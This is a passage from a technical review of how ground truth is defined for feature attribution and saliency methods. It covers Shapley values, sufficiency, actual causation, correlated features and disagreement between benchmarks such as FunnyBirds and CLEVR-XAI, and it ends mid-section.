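Removing pairs as well would distinguish all three rules. The drop for the pair minus the two single drops is 1 for "or", −1 for "and" and 0 for the sum. With five bird parts, this takes only ten more runs of the network. But removing pairs would not reveal that the five petals are redundant. A complete account requires running the network on every combination of parts, which takes 32 runs for five parts and 65,536 for sixteen patches.

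### Shapley values

The Shapley value uses all these combinations but condenses them into one number per part. Let v(S) be the output when only the parts in the set S are present, and let K be the number of parts. The value of part j is

φ_j = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The weights in the formula make every order of joining count equally. With two parts there are two orders:

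| | A joins first | A joins second | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B has the same values. The Shapley value distinguishes "A and B" from "A + B", which single removals couldn't do, but it gives each part 0.5 for both "or" and "and".

A better approximation would not break this tie, because it follows from two properties of the Shapley value. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list these among four properties that together only the Shapley value has. Efficiency, another name for completeness, requires the scores to add up to 1 for both rules. Symmetry requires parts with interchangeable roles to have equal scores. Any attribution with these two properties therefore gives one half to each square.

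The same thing happens with less symmetrical rules. Suppose one network recognises a species if it sees either the beak or both the wings and tail, while another needs the beak and at least one of the wings and tail. For a bird with all three parts, both networks have Shapley values of 2/3 for the beak and 1/6 each for the wings and tail. But covering the beak changes only the second network's answer. In general, swapping "and" and "or" throughout such a rule does not change the Shapley values.

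### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for an answer if removing it alone changes the answer. It is sufficient if the answer stays the same when everything else is removed. Each square is necessary but not sufficient in "A and B", and sufficient but not necessary in "A or B". A single removal tests only for necessity, so it misses both squares in the "or" case.

Parts may be sufficient only as a group. A minimal sufficient set is a group of parts that preserves the answer, but not if any member is removed. "A or B" has two such sets, {A} and {B}, and "A and B" has one, {A, B}.

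These sets distinguish "or" from "and", but they apply only to a yes-or-no outcome. For "A + B", someone must first choose such an outcome, for example "the count is 2", which behaves like "and", or "the count is at least 1", which behaves like "or".

### Causes and explanations

The "or" case is an old problem in the theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough to burn it down. Under the ordinary legal test, something is a cause only if the event would not have happened but for it. The forest would have burned down without the lightning, so the lightning fails the test, and the match fails for the same reason.

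Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. In both versions, the test can imagine that nobody drops the match. The lightning then makes the difference, so it is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. In the 2015 version, the test can hold other events only at their actual values. Since the match did fall, the lightning alone is not a cause. The lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause".

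If the fire needs both the lightning and the match, each is a cause under all three versions. The 2015 version distinguishes this case from the "or" case, which Halpern considers arguably an advantage. However, the result depends on which variables the causal model includes. If the model also records whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, the lightning and the match each become causes in the "or" case too.

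*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies this theory to networks. Its causal model contains the pixels and the output, with no causal links between pixels. An explanation is, roughly, a minimal set of pixels whose values guarantee the label in every situation under consideration, and at least one of these pixels must be part of an actual cause. For a classifier that outputs 1 if any of three pixels is on, each pixel that is on is an explanation by itself. The actual cause is the set of all pixels that are on, because the output changes only if all of them are turned off.

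So an "or" has several explanations and one joint cause, and the reverse is true of an "and". Chockler and Halpern criticise a 2021 definition by Mothilal and colleagues under which only the three pixels together would explain the output. They give the example of a cat that a network could recognise by its ears and nose, or by its tail and hind paws, and consider each pair a perfectly acceptable explanation.

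Causes can also have degrees. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern) defines a part's responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that part. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a pixel's sufficient responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel.

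| | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |
| Actual causes, 2001 and 2005 definitions | A; B | A; B |
| Actual causes, 2015 definition | A and B jointly | A; B |
| Responsibility of each square | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sufficient responsibility of each square | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows are exactly reversed. A benchmark that used "responsibility" as its ground truth would have to specify which of the two it uses, because a method could score well on one and badly on the other.

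Sufficiency also gives an answer when the object is absent, a case where identity masks fail. A scan shows no tumour only if there is none at any site, so the explanation has to cover all the likely sites. Chockler and Halpern suggest that, if doctors know the minimum size of a tumour, a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that would be enough.

Finding minimal sufficient sets exactly is intractable for real pictures, so Chockler, Kelly and colleagues built a tool, ReX, that approximates them. It divides a picture into four rectangles, masks every combination of them, and keeps dividing the rectangles that help preserve the label. After repeating this from random starting divisions, it ranks the pixels and adds them in order until the network returns the original label. The explanations cover 3% to 5% of the picture on average. In one photograph of a bus, the rear tyre was enough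 for the network to return the original label.

### Logic gates in trained networks

The three red-square networks follow their rules exactly, but trained networks may not. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) tested attribution methods on networks that had learned logical rules. It extended the experiments in *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) and covered 14 methods and 404,880 trained networks, including those retrained on masked data. Its 21 datasets are built from "and", "or" and "xor" gates, where "xor" is true if exactly one input is true. Most combine several gates, and all include inputs that have no effect on the label.

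The answer key consists of minimal sets of inputs. When an "and" gate is true, every input is needed. When it is false, one false input is enough to determine the output, and any other false inputs are redundant. The reverse holds for "or" gates. The researchers counted an error if a needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. They also measured how many of all the informative inputs, including redundant ones, scored below that level. The table shows the 2025 averages for networks with 100% test accuracy, with both classes weighted equally.

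| Method | Samples with a needed input ranked too low | Informative inputs ranked too low |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 22% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% | 22% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% | 26% |
| Feature permutation | 35% | 28% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% | 36% |
| LRP | 46% | 39% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 39% |

Even Integrated Gradients, the best of the 14 methods, failed on about a quarter of the samples. Many methods performed worse when all the inputs were needed than when some were redundant, while Grad-CAM performed worse with redundancy. All methods performed poorly on "xor".

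The researchers treated each method's negative numbers in whichever way gave the fewest errors, which makes the scores favourable. But the scoring is also strict, because a sample fails if even one irrelevant input is rated highly.

The blame problem also arises here, because an irrelevant input can shift a network's raw output without changing its answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this limitation. They generated every possible combination of inputs, so changing one irrelevant input at a time could measure these shifts directly without giving the network anything unfamiliar.

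In a further test, the researchers masked every input that scored no higher than the best-scoring irrelevant one, then trained new networks on what remained. Truth tables show how often the remaining inputs determine the answer. The difference between this figure and the new networks' accuracy averaged from 22 percentage points for Integrated Gradients to 54 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Allowing for educated guesses about the masked inputs reduced the differences to between 4 and 21 points. The researchers conclude that the pattern of masked inputs partly revealed the class.

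### What to put in place of a removed part

A network needs a number for every input, so removing a part always means replacing its value with another. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: zero, the average value in the data, a value sampled from the data, or a structured substitute such as a blurred copy of the picture.

Different replacement values can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, suppose a feature is always either 2 or 6, equally often, and a model computes f(x) = (x − 4)². For the input x = 6, the output is 4. Replacing x with its mean, 4, changes the output to 0, which suggests that the feature matters, while replacing it with 2 leaves the output at 4, which suggests that it doesn't.

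| Replacement | Output after removal | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 16 | −12 |
| Mean, which is 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sampled values, averaging the outputs for 2 and 6 | 4 | 0 |

Zero and 4 never occur in the data, so the model's outputs at those values may have no practical meaning. The sampled replacement stays within the data and correctly shows that the feature never changes the output in practice, but it does not reveal that the model computes something from the feature.

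Replacing pixels with black can't remove a black object from a black background, because nothing changes. ReX has a related limitation, since its explanations are sufficient only relative to the chosen masking value. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues note that if the model gives the fully masked picture the same label as the original, the only minimal explanation is the empty set.

### Two identical features, one of them unread

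When features are correlated, sampled replacements can be interventional, ignoring the features still present, or observational, matching them:

v_int(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest)

v_obs(S) = average of f(X) given that X_S = x_S

Here x_S stands for the known values and X for a random case from the data.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the difference with two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model reads only x_1, so f(x_1, x_2) = x_1. For the input (1, 1), the calculations are:

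| Known features | Interventional average | Observational average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x_1 | 1 | 1 |
| x_2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x_1** | **1/2** | **1/4** |
| **Shapley value of x_2** | **0** | **1/4** |

The averages differ only when x_2 alone is known. Because x_1 is always 1 when x_2 = 1, the observational average of the output is then 1. This gives x_2 half of the credit, although the model does not use it. The interventional average gives x_2 no credit, but computing it requires running the model on (0, 1), a combination that never occurs.

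In the observational column, as in "A or B", either feature is enough and the second adds nothing, so redundancy in the data looks the same as an "or" in the model. Removing only x_1 and filling it in from x_2 also leaves the output unchanged, so even the feature that the model reads has an importance of 0.

### The dispute over correlated features

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional average with an argument about causes:

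1. An attribution should explain the output of the model, which is a technical system, and not the world outside it.
2. The model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the features in the world.
3. The effect of an input is what happens when someone sets it by hand and leaves the other inputs alone.
4. Setting one input by hand carries no information about the others, so their replacement values should ignore it.

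To support premise 3, they distinguish a feature of the real object from the number entered into the model. For example, a clerk can change the age entered on a form without changing the applicant's actual age.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with observational averages but computed interventional averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages were right from the start. They warn against "improving" the approximation and name Aas and colleagues, who had done so.

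Aas and colleagues begin from a different idea of what v(S) represents:

1. v(S) should be the best prediction of the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S.
2. If squared error measures the quality of a prediction, the best one is the observational average.
3. Real features are rarely independent, so ignoring their correlations can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

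Both sides' arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about what it means to remove a feature. Janzing and colleagues take it to mean changing a number that enters the model, while Aas and colleagues take it to mean withholding information from someone who is predicting the output.

An experiment can't show which of these meanings is right if it assumes one of them from the start. Janzing and colleagues tested both averages on linear models, using weight × (value − mean) as the correct score for each feature. For a linear model, interventional Shapley values equal that expression apart from sampling error, so they came much closer than the observational values. Aas and colleagues similarly measure accuracy by the distance from observational Shapley values, which favours their own method.

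In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) offer two arguments that rely less on the definition. One is that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is uncontrolled, because it wasn't trained on them. They tested this with 10,000 artificial data points of 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the five largest scores.

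Interventional explanations were wrong for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Observational explanations were wrong far less often. Interventional sampling mixes features from points near 0 with features from points near 1, which creates artificial outliers. The test uses an a priori key based on the data, and the detector may not follow that key exactly. Still, someone who asks why a point was flagged wants to know what makes it unusual, and artificial outliers make that harder to see.

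Frye and colleagues also argue that models with the same outputs on all realistic inputs should have the same explanation. In the example with two equal features, the models x_1, x_2 and (x_1 + x_2)/2 give the same outputs on real data. Their interventional values for the input (1, 1) are (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4), while the observational values are (1/4, 1/4) for all three.

This matters for detecting discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The interventional importance of sex fell to zero in the altered version, but the observational explanations of the two versions remained similar.

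Zero is the correct value for sex if a regulator wants to know whether the network reads that entry, but it is misleading if the regulator wants to know whether predictions still differ between men and women. The observational value doesn't show whether the network reads the entry, because it may credit sex either way.

Frye and colleagues also show that if a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, v_obs(S) is the probability of the label given the features in S, which doesn't depend on the model. They checked this on survey data about drug use with ten features, training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features. The average gains in accuracy from adding each feature agreed with the observational values of a single model trained on all ten.

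This supports Chen and colleagues, who reject the premise that one average must be right for every purpose. In their loan and gene experiments, the interventional average was more useful to the applicant and the observational average to the biologist. Changing the model could also help the biologist. Their first gene model tended to use only one of several correlated genes. When a model spread its weights over the correlated genes, the interventional values reflected the correlations too.

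The interventional average is better suited to an answer key that describes a trained network, because it assigns no importance to inputs the network doesn't use. It does create unfamiliar inputs, but training the network with missing parts can reduce this problem. An observational average could assign almost no importance to any part. In FunnyBirds, for example, when the beak is removed, the other four parts nearly always identify the class, so the average would usually put the same beak back and assign it no importance. A designer can avoid choosing between the two averages by varying the parts independently, because the averages are then equal.

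## Whether benchmarks built on different definitions agree

People use benchmarks to choose an attribution method, so it matters whether different benchmarks would favour the same one. The definitions can give different ground truths for the same image, so they could favour different methods. Published benchmarks do have different winners, but they also differ in their networks, images and scoring measures, so the definitions may not be the cause.

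### No common winner

In their February 2026 review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found no consensus among the sixteen image benchmarks on which of the 32 methods was best. They noted that some methods never came first on any benchmark, and suggested that these may be unreliable. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tables of numbers, also found that no method was best in all conditions.

That suggestion is weak because sixteen benchmarks with one winner each can have at most sixteen winners, so at least half of the 32 methods would never win even if all were equally good. Many methods also had few chances to win. The review's counts add up to 126 pairings of a method with a benchmark, out of a possible 16 × 32 = 512, and thirteen methods appeared in only one benchmark.

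The reviewers also expected networks designed to be interpretable to beat methods that explain an ordinary network after training. Only two benchmarks included interpretable networks. On FunnyBirds, the interpretable BagNet had the highest overall score (0.90), which averages three aspects of explanation quality. On single deletion alone, however, RISE on a vision transformer (0.79) beat BagNet (0.76). On the mosaics of *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, the interpretable B-cos network did not come first, which the reviewers attribute to the benchmark's need for a highly accurate network.

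The table lists the leading methods on the main benchmarks, leaving out specially designed networks.

| Benchmark | Definition | Network | Scoring measure | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arras and colleagues, CLEVR-XAI, 2020 | Identity | Relation Network | Mass and rank accuracy | LRP |
| Arias-Duart and colleagues, Focus, 2021 | Identity | Several convolutional networks | Share of relevance in the right cells | Grad-CAM and LRP |
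| Yang and Kim, BAM, 2019 | A priori (order) | ResNet-50 | Model contrast | TCAV, then Grad-CAM |
| | | | Input dependence | Grad-CAM and gradient |
| Mamalakis and colleagues, 2022 | A priori (sign) | Convolutional network | Correlation | LRP, composite rule |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, 2023 | A priori (size) | Convolutional network | Earth mover's distance | Guided Backprop |
| Hesse and colleagues, FunnyBirds, 2023 | Interventions | VGG16 | Single deletion | Grad-CAM |
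| | | ResNet-50 | Single deletion | Integrated Gradients |
| | | ViT-B/16 | Single deletion | RISE |
| Hesse and colleagues, photographs, 2024 | Interventions | ResNet-50 | Rank correlation | Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, silhouettes, 2026 | Interventions | ResNet-50 | SIM | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients |
| | | | AUC, KL divergence | LIME |

A benchmark's definition of ground truth isn't enough to predict which explanation method will rank first. Grad-CAM ranks first on at least one benchmark under each of the three definitions, and five different methods rank first across the intervention-based benchmarks.

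### One name, several methods

LRP did best on both CLEVR-XAI and the task with circles and squares, but this doesn't show that an identity key and an a priori key agree, because the winning versions of LRP were different. The best version on CLEVR-XAI used the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, but that rule had the lowest correlation with the key on circles and squares.

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if the methods share choices such as the baseline and how the input is altered. The same caution applies to comparing benchmarks, since a method's settings can change its rank. On CLEVR-XAI, for instance, a black baseline would have moved Integrated Gradients from third place to near the bottom.

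### The form of the answer key

The LRP results also depend on the form of the key, because the key for circles and squares penalises attributions with the wrong sign, which a mask can't do.

The form of the answer key matters even when every key comes from the same measurements. Suppose that removing only a bird's beak, tail, wings, feet or eyes lowers the network's score by 4.0, 3.0, 2.5, 1.0 or 0.5, respectively. Heatmap A gives these parts 20%, 33%, 44%, 2% and 1% of the relevance, and heatmap B gives them 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%. A yes-or-no key might mark the three most important parts, a ranked key would list all five in order, and a numerical key would give each part's share of the sum of the five drops.

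| | Yes-or-no key: share on the marked parts | Ranked key: rank correlation | Numerical key: SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| Heatmap B | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Heatmap A wins with the yes-or-no key and loses with the other two, although the definition, network and picture are the same.

Some benchmarks also apply a threshold to turn the heatmap into a yes-or-no map. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that the choice of threshold alone can change how methods rank and recommends scores that don't depend on a single threshold.

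### The scoring measure

In the September 2026 silhouette test, LIME came last on SIM but first on AUC, and it also did best on a third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = sum over all pixels of g_j × log(g_j / e_j)

where g is the key and e the heatmap, each scaled to add up to 1, and a small constant prevents division by zero. Lower is better. LIME scored 1.217 and the other methods between 1.551 and 1.915.

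This measure heavily penalises a heatmap that assigns almost no relevance to an important part. Suppose the key divides the relevance equally between two of five parts. A heatmap that puts everything on one of those two parts has a SIM of 0.5, while a heatmap spread evenly over all five has a SIM of 0.4. With a constant of 0.0001, their divergences are about 3.9 and 0.9, so the evenly spread heatmap scores worse on SIM but better on divergence. LIME may have benefited from this, because it separated the bird from the background but didn't identify which parts of the bird mattered.

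The same method sometimes ranks first on every measure. In the time-series test from the same benchmark, RISE came first on all three measures. On CLEVR-XAI, LRP came first and Grad-CAM last on both mass accuracy and rank accuracy.

Benchmarks can disagree more when they test for different errors. Guided Backprop ranked first on the 2023 pictures of geometric shapes, but on BAM its heatmaps barely changed as the dog became less useful to the network. Every shape in the 2023 pictures affects the label, so a method that only outlines visible objects can score well. BAM exposes such a method by comparing networks whose heatmaps for the same picture should differ.

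Arras and colleagues noticed a similar conflict with a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues, who randomised a network's weights and checked whether its heatmaps changed. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed that test and Guided Backprop failed, but on CLEVR-XAI Guided Backprop scored higher than both. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising the weights has too little to do with explaining a real prediction. Both results can be right, because a heatmap can highlight the correct object and still depend too little on the network.

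### The network

FunnyBirds applies the same pictures, procedure and measures to three networks, so the effect of the network is easier to see. The method with the best single-deletion score differs between networks, but the ResNet-50 scores compared here span only 0.53 to 0.59, and retraining a network changed such scores by up to 0.03. The difference is clearer in the overall scores, where Grad-CAM led on VGG16 with 0.86 but scored only 0.66 on the transformer, while Integrated Gradients scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on all three.

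On photographs, Hesse and colleagues found that explanation methods ranked in a fairly stable order across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, even though their scores changed a lot. Across a wider range of networks, Grad-CAM or its close relative XGrad-CAM tended to lead on networks where explanations scored well, while Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline tended to lead on those where they scored poorly. They suggest that the last layer may be enough to explain a simple network, whereas a more complex one requires a method that goes back to the pixels.

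The same dependence on the network appears in medical imaging. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites work by Arun and colleagues (2021) in which XRAI, a method that scores regions of an image, gave the most repeatable results on one network design but not on another.

### What the review can show

The review shows that ranking first on one benchmark is poor evidence that a method will rank first on another. The review can't show how much of this disagreement comes from the definitions, because the benchmarks differ in several ways at once.

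Some of these differences are closely linked. In the review, the form of the answer key and the type of scoring measure have a Cramér's V of 0.91, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and all twelve benchmarks with yes-or-no keys measure spatial overlap. Only one of the sixteen benchmarks, FunnyBirds, uses interventions, so any of its peculiarities could look like an effect of the intervention definition.

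### Changing only the definition

A small calculation shows that the definition alone can reverse a ranking. Take the earlier model f(x) = x_1 − x_2 at the input (4, 3), where x_2 is a suppressor variable, unrelated to the label. Setting one feature at a time to zero gives importances of 4 and −3. Without signs and scaled to add up to 1, this key is (4/7, 3/7). The association definition allows importance only on x_1, so its key is (1, 0). Integrated Gradients returns (4, −3) and the activation pattern (1, 0), which gives these SIM scores:

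| | Removal key | Association key |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Activation pattern | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The model, data, explanations and measure are the same in both columns.

A similar test of trained image networks would use one network, one set of pictures and one heatmap per method and picture. For each picture, researchers would write an identity key and a removal key, each marking the same parts yes or no, then score every heatmap against both keys with the same measure. They would need pictures for which the keys differ, because identical keys can't produce different rankings. Repeating the test on retrained networks would show whether the difference between the rankings is larger than chance variation.

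### FunnyBirds: class rules and measured removals

FunnyBirds comes closest to this test because it scores the same explanations against both the class rules and measured removals. A bird's class depends on its combination of parts, so the designers know which sets of parts are enough to identify it. Hesse and colleagues use these sets in the controlled synthetic data check:

CSDC = average over pictures of [largest value of |P ∩ S_i| / |S_i| over all i]

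P is the set of parts that the explanation marks as important, and S_1, S_2, … are the sets that are sufficient under the class rules. Suppose that a class can be identified from either the beak and tail or the wings, feet and eyes. An explanation that marks the beak and wings covers half of the first set and a third of the second. The score is the largest of these fractions, here 1/2, because nobody knows which set the network uses.

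This check rests on the same argument as identity benchmarks: a network that classifies the birds accurately must use at least one sufficient set. The check excludes misclassified pictures, and tests confirmed that networks can't do better than guessing when all the parts are missing.

The protocol obtains P from a heatmap by marking every part that holds more than a threshold share of the total relevance. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, which used the protocol in November 2026, describes a search over thresholds from 1% to 50%. The search balances leaving out important parts against marking unimportant ones, which matters because an explanation that marks all five parts always has a CSDC of 1.

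The table shows the 2023 results for the transformer. The preservation check keeps only the parts in P and records how often the network's predicted class stays the same.

| Method | CSDC (class rules) | Preservation check (network) | Single deletion (network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.96 | – |
| Chefer LRP | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
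| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Rollout | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

CSDC and single deletion give almost unrelated rankings on two of the three networks. Among methods with both scores, the rank correlation is 0.04 on the transformer, 0 on ResNet-50 and 0.5 on VGG16. Integrated Gradients with absolute values has the highest CSDC on all three networks but never the highest single-deletion score. On the transformer, it scores 0.17 higher than RISE on CSDC and 0.16 lower on single deletion. Both gaps are well above the changes after retraining the transformer, which were at most 0.066 for CSDC and 0.031 for single deletion in the pairings checked.

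This looks like strong evidence that the definition matters, but the two scores also measure different things. CSDC measures whether the marked parts are enough to identify the class, while single deletion compares the ranking of all five parts when each is removed alone.

The preservation check helps to separate these explanations. Like CSDC, it tests whether the marked parts are sufficient, but it uses the network's behaviour instead of the class rules. The two checks rank the methods identically on the transformer and VGG16, and differ only by a tie on ResNet-50. So in FunnyBirds, replacing the class rules with the network's behaviour changes the ranking very little if the check still tests sufficiency, but the ranking does change when the check tests the effect of removing single parts.

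The two checks agree partly because of how they were set up. Both use the same marked parts, and marking more parts tends to raise both scores. Training on incomplete birds also taught the networks to follow the class rules when parts are missing. The two scores might differ much more for a network that had learned a shortcut.

### From synthetic pictures to photographs

The most direct evidence suggests that rankings do not carry over well to photographs. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) tested the same methods on FunnyBirds and on ImageNet photographs, using the same three network designs. The scores are average rank correlations with the measured effects of removals.

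| Method | FunnyBirds | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.271 | 0.242 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.200 | 0.295 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |

The order is exactly reversed. Hesse and colleagues had found part of this reversal in 2024. For Integrated Gradients, a black baseline worked better than a uniform one on FunnyBirds but worse on photographs.

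The two tests also differ in what they remove from an image and how they replace it. FunnyBirds removes bird parts of different shapes, while the photograph test deletes one of sixteen square patches. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic birds, with textured parts and photographic backgrounds, and their results hardly changed. This suggests that realistic textures alone don't explain the reversal, although those birds still had the same five parts and simple class rules.

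A method's rank can also depend on how closely it resembles the test. KernelSHAP scored 0.447 on photographs, more than any method in the table, but You's paper lists it separately because it used the same patch deletions as the ground truth. On FunnyBirds, it scored 0.299, slightly below RISE.

Findings about networks carry over somewhat better between FunnyBirds and photographs. In both cases, BagNet does well and explanations of VGG16 generally score higher than explanations of ResNet-50. But on FunnyBirds, most methods had higher single-deletion scores on the transformer than on ResNet-50, while on photographs they generally scored lower.

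Yang and Kim accept that success on BAM doesn't guarantee success on natural images, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. This is reasonable if the failure comes from a general weakness, such as ignoring the network, but less convincing if it comes from something specific to the test. Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI but did well on mosaics of photographs. Arras and colleagues attribute its low scores to the way it averages the gradient over all positions. This averaging makes no difference in the many image classifiers that average their last layer. Similarly, DeepLIFT came last of the four methods on FunnyBirds but first on photographs.

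Photographs also have no independent answer key to show which ranking is right. You's comparison shows that two removal tests disagree, but either test could be the less reliable. A stricter comparison would divide both the bird pictures and the photographs into the same square patches, delete them by the same rule, and train both sets of networks on pictures with missing patches. If the rankings still reversed, the shape of the parts and the removal rule could not explain the reversal.

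## Whether each decision has a single correct explanation

Scoring a heatmap against an answer key makes sense only if the key is right and conflicting answers are wrong. In their review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues affirm the underlying assumption: a task can have several correct explanations, but a single case has only one. There is a natural argument for this:

1. A trained network is a fixed function that makes one definite calculation for each input.
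2. A correct explanation describes that calculation.
3. So each decision has one correct explanation.

A decision can have more than one correct explanation, because one calculation can have several true descriptions. For min(x_1, x_2), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divide the credit between the inputs differently, and both describe the function accurately. An attribution reduces a whole network to a few numbers, and someone has to decide what those numbers measure.

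The more detail an answer key contains, the more it depends on the assumption that each decision has a single correct explanation. Many different heatmaps can match the same mask, but if the key gives exact sizes, only one set of proportions is correct.

### Stating the question first

Haufe and colleagues hold that "correct" has no meaning until someone has stated formally what an explanation should reveal. Their argument runs as follows:

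1. An attribution is a list of numbers, and the numbers explain nothing until someone defines what they mean.
2. People want explanations for different purposes, which require different information.
3. So each purpose needs its own formal problem, with its own standard of correctness.

No single explanation can answer, for example, the different questions of a regulator, a physician and a developer. The regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model's decisions. The physician wants to know whether a clinical model relies on biologically irrelevant features. The developer wants to know which features a model uses at all, so they can drop the rest.

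Researchers usually invent an algorithm and then look for uses. Haufe and colleagues want them to start by finding out what people need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it. They cite work by Karimi and colleagues on algorithmic recourse, which looks for the smallest changes that would reverse a decision such as a loan refusal. Stating this problem formally showed that a general solution requires complete knowledge of how the variables affect one another, which observational data can't provide.

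Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no formal check can show whether a formal problem captures what people wanted to know, so they recommend seeking consensus among experts from different fields.

Their argument also counts against their own requirement that important features be associated with the label, which they consider necessary for diagnosing models, among other purposes. Following this requirement could lead the developer to drop a suppressor that the model needs. The requirement suits a biologist looking for causes of a disease better than a developer looking for unused inputs.

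### A fixed question can have several answers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes a similar position but adds a condition for uniqueness. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model of a network and judges it by how well it answers questions about the network. Researchers must choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they allow, and a measure of error D. The best explanation e then has the lowest value of

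L(e) = average over the questions of D(network's answer, e's answer)

Before these choices, no explanation is the correct one. After them, it is an objective fact about the network which explanation is best, but two or more explanations may tie for the lowest L. The problem is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest L.

The earlier network "A or B", which outputs 1 if at least one of two red squares is present, shows how this works. Suppose that an explanation gives the squares scores a and b, and predicts that the output is the sum of the scores of the squares present. The questions ask for the output with both squares, with only A, with only B and with neither. With squared error,

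L = 1/4 × [(a + b − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)²]

The lowest value is 1/12, at a = b = 2/3. This explanation is the only best one, although it isn't exact, because no sum of two scores can reproduce an "or". Changing the questions or the allowed explanations changes the result:

| Questions about the output | Allowed explanations | Best scores (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations | Any two numbers | (2/3, 2/3) |
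| Both squares or neither | Any two numbers | Every pair with a + b = 1 |
| All four combinations | Only one square may have a score | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

In the last row, a benchmark with (1, 0) as its answer key would wrongly reject (0, 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the best explanations in such cases. It also concedes that researchers could choose the questions and the allowed explanations so that their preferred explanation scores best, and asks only that they disclose their choices.

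In small trained networks, several explanations often pass the same test equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the algorithm that a network's neurons carry out. They fixed the behaviour to explain and the test an explanation had to pass, and used networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, they found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each computed XOR perfectly when run alone. On average, the neurons of each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

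They also searched the same network for places where it might carry out each of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

These explanations describe neurons, so the result doesn't show that attributions are equally ambiguous. A gradient, for example, has only one value at a given input. The test for circuits is also lenient, because a circuit passes if it can produce the right output alone, even when the full network doesn't depend on it. Redundant circuits therefore pass, just as either square is sufficient in "A or B". Stricter tests might reject many of them, although Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations still left more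 than one.

Some researchers also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. But this doesn't justify a benchmark that accepts only one explanation as correct.

### Different methods, different answers

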